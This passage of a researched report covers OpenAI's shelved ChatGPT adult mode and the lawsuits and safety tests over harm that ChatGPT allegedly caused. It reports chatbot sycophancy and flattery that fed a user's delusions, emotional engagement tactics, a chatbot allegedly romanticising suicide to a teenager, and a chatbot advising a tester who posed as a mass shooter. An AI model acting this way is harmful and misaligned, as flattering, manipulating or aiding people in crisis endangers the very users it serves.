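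OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing that training proved difficult. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026), citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that when engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. OpenAI had faced a similar problem in 2021, when a role-playing game built on its technology kept producing abusive fantasies. Altman had cited "new tools" in October 2025, but the company evidently still had no dependable tool for filtering out such material.

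### Objections inside the company

A few hours before Altman's post, OpenAI introduced its well-being council, a group of eight outside experts. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Altman had already promised erotica and named the month when the company told the Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being.

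OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the members objected unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in an unhealthy way, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it intended to go ahead anyway.

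The advisers' unanimity is more telling than the memorable phrase, which expresses a fear about a product that nobody outside the company had used. OpenAI had picked these advisers itself, and none supported its plan on the first major question it is known to have put to them. According to The Decoder, some employees shared their worries and warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting their real social and romantic relationships.

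Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, had opposed adult mode before the council did. Her concerns were user well-being and child safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026). OpenAI fired her in early January, after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the Wall Street Journal, in a statement reprinted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised" at the company, according to Landymore in Futurism. The public record does not settle which account is right.

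### What a 12 percent error rate means

OpenAI had introduced its age-prediction system in most markets by the end of January 2026. Such a system can mistake an adult for a minor, which is annoying for the adult, or a minor for an adult, which would have mattered most for adult mode.

The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point the system misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would mean about 12 million of them being treated as adults.

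Fewer than 12 million minors would have seen erotica because of this mistake, since reaching that number would have required every one of them to look for adult mode and meet no further check. The rate may also have improved after the measurement. But the figure leaves out teenagers whom the system classified correctly but who used a parent's account, so it is an upper limit only for exposure through misclassification.

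OpenAI could have reduced the 12 percent by having the system classify more users as minors, but then more adults would have had to prove their age. If ChatGPT had about 800 million adult users a week, misclassifying another 1 percent of them would have affected 8 million people.

A separate proof of age, such as an identity document, would have changed the calculation much more. Suppose, using invented proportions, that a quarter of the 12 million misclassified teenagers tried to open adult mode, and that a document check stopped 95 percent of them. About 150,000 would have got through, rather than 3 million. It therefore matters whether OpenAI meant to require such a check from everyone. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults", which suggests that it did, but The Next Web described an approach that relied on age prediction rather than hard identity checks. Checking everyone's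 documents would also have reduced privacy, since adults would have had to identify themselves to have sexual conversations.

OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. Both may be true, but an error rate that is normal for the industry can still be too high for a particular use. If the system wrongly switches off a few restrictions on violent fiction for one teenager in eight, the harm is probably modest, but it is probably more serious if the same teenagers can have sexual conversations with a chatbot that many people already treat as a confidant. Even a perfect age check would not have addressed the council's other objection, which was about adults becoming dependent.

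### Why OpenAI gave up the plan, at least for now

OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It added that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that they were alarmed because Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had just generated sexualised images of children and of real people who had not consented. Some employees doubted that erotica had anything to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or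 your family".

In the same week, OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT to concentrate on coding assistants and other tools for work. Gus Hurwitz, a technology law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he saw the shelving first of all as "a pure business decision", made when OpenAI would not want to frighten potential investors.

These explanations are compatible, and the order of events suggests that safety advice alone was not enough to stop the plan. OpenAI continued with it for about two months after its own council unanimously objected, and dropped it once investors were uneasy, the engineering had proved difficult and management wanted fewer side projects. The sources do not show which of these factors was decisive.

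However much the research explanation really mattered, it is a problem for Altman's October claim. If OpenAI lacked evidence in March 2026 about how erotic chats affect users and their attachment to AI, it also lacked that evidence when he cited progress on mental health as a reason to relax the rules. This weakens the inference from that progress to the safety of erotica, though it does not show that he was wrong about ChatGPT's handling of psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

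### The case for letting adults decide

Altman's principle of treating adults like adults has a justification beyond a wish for growth. Written erotica is an old and mostly legal form of entertainment, and OpenAI estimates that only 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A ban restricts everyone to protect a small group, without good evidence that erotica would harm that group.

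The large companies' retreat from adult content may not protect users, because they can go elsewhere. About one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to Brigham Young University research cited by Axios. A study by the investment firm Ark Invest, cited by Fortune (2025), found that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5 percent of a market once dominated by the subscription site OnlyFans, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expected the retreat to leave this business to smaller, more entrepreneurial companies. Those companies may have fewer safety staff than OpenAI and attract less scrutiny.

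This argument is stronger for an occasional erotic story than for a sexual relationship with a chatbot that is available at any hour and adapts to the user, because such a relationship could deepen the dependence that the council feared. OpenAI could have allowed explicit fiction while keeping ChatGPT from playing the user's lover, but no report on adult mode describes such a limit.

In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, described adult mode as postponed but not cancelled. The mode had no launch date, and ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual content. OpenAI had moved faster on restrictions for young users. In August it began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company would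 try to enrol all young users automatically.

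## Lawsuits and safety tests since the announcement

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Nine American states had also sued. Nearly all of these suits came after Altman's October 2025 post, but many concern earlier harm. A suit counts directly against his word "mitigated" only if the harm happened after OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025. Earlier harm, such as a death in the summer of 2025, is part of the problem he said the company had since reduced.

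Paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o until February 2026, so someone harmed after the October update may never have used the updated model. Such a case would not be evidence about GPT-5, but it would still count against Altman's claim, which was about ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's rerouting of acutely distressed conversations was also supposed to protect people who had chosen GPT-4o.

| Case | Filed | Alleged harm | Model | Counts against "mitigated"? |
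|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | August 2025 | Death, April 2025 | GPT-4o | No |
| Seven California suits | November 2025 | Four deaths and three cases of delusion, in or after April 2025 | GPT-4o | Probably not |
| Tumbler Ridge (seven suits) | April 2026 | School shooting, February 2026 | GPT-4o, according to Florida | Unclear |
| Nelson | May 2026 | Fatal overdose, 2025 | GPT-4o, according to Florida | Probably not |
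| Habib | October 2026 | Death, April 2026 | Not named, but almost certainly later than GPT-4o | Yes, if the allegations are true |
| Hill and Works | October 2026 | Psychosis over several months | Not named | Unclear |

### The GPT-4o cases

On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, two groups that sue technology companies, filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), the survivors allege that ChatGPT gave them delusions that led to involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt. The plaintiffs in all seven suits blame GPT-4o, which they say OpenAI released too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

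Allan Brooks, one of the survivors, is a Toronto recruiter who believed he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) names GPT-4o as the defective product. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead, examined Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

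Later in November, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the seven suits and the Raine case to go before one judge. In their petition, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they described all eight cases as involving GPT-4o and harm that arose "in or after April 2025". They had reason to stress the similarities, since courts coordinate cases that share questions of fact or law. Still, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so these suits are weak evidence about the October update.

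These cases may even slightly support OpenAI's claim. If the company cut bad replies by 65 percent between August and October, the worst cases should mostly involve the older model, as these do. But the improvement could hurt OpenAI in court, because it suggests that the company could have made ChatGPT safer earlier.

The growing number of suits is also a poor measure of what happened after October. The lawyers wrote in the November petition that they were already investigating "dozens of other potential claimants", so many of the suits filed in 2026 could come from a backlog. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, dates from June 2026 but concerns GPT-4o.

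Families need time to find the conversations, find a lawyer and prepare a complaint, so some lawsuits over harm in 2026 may not appear until 2027 or later. A small number of lawsuits about newer models would therefore not show that those models were safe.

### Harm after the October update

On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In seven federal suits reported by Michigan Public, families of the injured and dead accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". Florida's attorney general says the shooter used GPT-4o.

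The attack came after the October update, but that does not show when the relevant conversations took place. The families' complaint focuses more on what OpenAI did with a warning than on what ChatGPT wrote to someone in distress. This is relevant to the "new tools" in Altman's post because a system that detects danger protects people only if the company acts on what it finds.

The Habib case is the clearest challenge to Altman's claim. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence unprompted. His father, Charbel, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life lived well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families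 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

According to the suit, Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. In April, it allegedly went along with his request to schedule social media posts for after his death.

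The project, now called Tech Justice Law, represents the family. Its announcement of the suit did not identify the model he had used (Tech Justice Law, 2026). But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and GPT-5.1 on 11 March. By late March he was almost certainly talking to a newer model, released after the company had spent months working on how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users.

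If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT failed in two ways. The early conversations resemble the gradually developing cases that outside testers found chatbots handled badly in 2025. Tech Justice Law says Mathias had no history of mental health problems, so there may have been little for a system to detect at first. The later failure would be harder to excuse, because by then he had told ChatGPT plainly that he was thinking about suicide.

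A month before the October post, Altman had promised that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of suicidal minors. It is unclear from public accounts of the suit whether OpenAI's age-prediction system had identified Mathias as a minor, or whether his parents had linked their account to his to receive alerts. OpenAI began rolling out its stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, four months after he died.

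One death can't disprove that the risks had fallen, but it is a more serious problem for Altman's conclusion that OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". OpenAI might reply that it never meant to relax them for teenagers or people in crisis, but that exception only works if ChatGPT recognises such users. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not act on an unmistakable sign.

Tech Justice Law announced suits by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works along with Habib's on 16 October 2026. Hill had longed to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Both say that months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic, and both are now recovering. The announcement does not give the dates of the conversations or the models used, so it does not show whether the October update should have protected them.

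### The state suits and the October post

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). Florida is suing mainly under its consumer protection law, which allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

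The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a suit about deceptive safety claims, does not cite the October post in its 171 paragraphs of background and factual allegations. Florida instead attacks OpenAI's general assurances that safety is central to its mission, and the company's messages to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The complaint also quotes Altman's remark at a conference in April 2025, on the day Adam Raine died, that the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low".

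Florida's lawyers may have doubted the post and still left it out, because a claim to have "mitigated" a risk is hard to prove false. Even a small improvement would arguably satisfy it. A promise that a product is safe for children is easier to challenge, by pointing to children who came to harm.

On 14 October 2026, exactly a year after Altman's post, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts, but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages in their complaints. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds. The states cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also object to the collection of children's data and to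 AI agents that act against their users' wishes.

Bernard and Hendrix give several examples of what the states call a façade of safety, including OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings it gave its app. Their list is only a selection, and it does not include the October post. The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people talking. This argument bears on Altman's assurance that the company was not "usage-maxxing", though the states never quote that assurance.

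### The tests that Florida relies on

Florida supports its case with research as well as individual tragedies, but much of its evidence on how chatbots answer troubled teenagers dates from August 2025, before Altman's claim. That month the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in which researchers posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. In another study, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark put bad ideas to a group of chatbots that, according to Florida, included ChatGPT. In 90 percent of cases they supported a depressed teenager's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact.

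Both results are disturbing, but neither study could have tested the October update. They are evidence of the problem Altman said he had mitigated, but they don't show how much of it remained.

Some of the chatbot behaviour reported in later research is hard to date or to attribute to ChatGPT. In November 2025, the Washington Post published an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The analysis came out less than six weeks after the October update, so many of the conversations probably took place before the update. In a Florida Atlantic University survey reported in May 2026, 13 percent of teenagers who used AI chatbots said that one had exposed them to suicidal messages, and 15 percent said that one had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. The survey covered chatbots in general, and teenagers may have been recalling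 conversations from before the update.

One test in the complaint clearly used a later version of ChatGPT. In May 2026, the journalist Mark Follman wrote in Mother Jones that he had pretended to plan a mass shooting. When he asked about weapons and referred to school shootings, ChatGPT told him that a particular rifle "could be a great choice for your needs". This is strong evidence that some safeguards were still failing seven months after the October post. But the test concerned violence, and ChatGPT could still have become better at comforting suicidal users.

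### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI has answered some of these cases with a similar argument about dates. In May 2026, the mother of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose in 2025, sued OpenAI over drug advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave him. A spokesperson called the death heartbreaking and said that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. That is relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe now, but not to whether OpenAI was at fault when Nelson used it. The argument would be much weaker in Habib's case, because he died six months after Altman declared the problems mitigated.

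In June 2026 the mother of Alice Carrier, a Canadian woman who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, among other claims. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, responding to that case and to shootings in Florida, said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals. Even if this is true, it may not be enough, since OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

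In a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI's broadest defence is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. If the courts accept OpenAI's argument, the families' strict liability claims would fail. They could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable care. The families reply that OpenAI made deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these are product defects.

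### Where the California cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve suits to be coordinated as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Under coordination, one judge manages the pretrial work the cases share, such as the exchange of evidence and arguments over the law, but the cases can still be tried separately.

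By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court that the number could reach 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases.

As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective, whether it caused any of these deaths, or whether OpenAI deceived the public about safety. Plaintiffs have won some procedural rulings. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had objected that the family was already suing in a California state court on behalf of his mother's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's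 *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge rejected that objection without deciding whether ChatGPT was to blame.

The lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence about Altman's claim than the complaints contain. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the first eight cases alone would require terabytes of records and testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees. The records could include the absolute rate of bad replies, which OpenAI left out in October 2025. But the court may keep them confidential, and lawyers whose clients used GPT-4o have less reason to ask about later models. The Habibs' lawyers will need to ask about those models, because their case depends on what ChatGPT was like in the spring of 2026.
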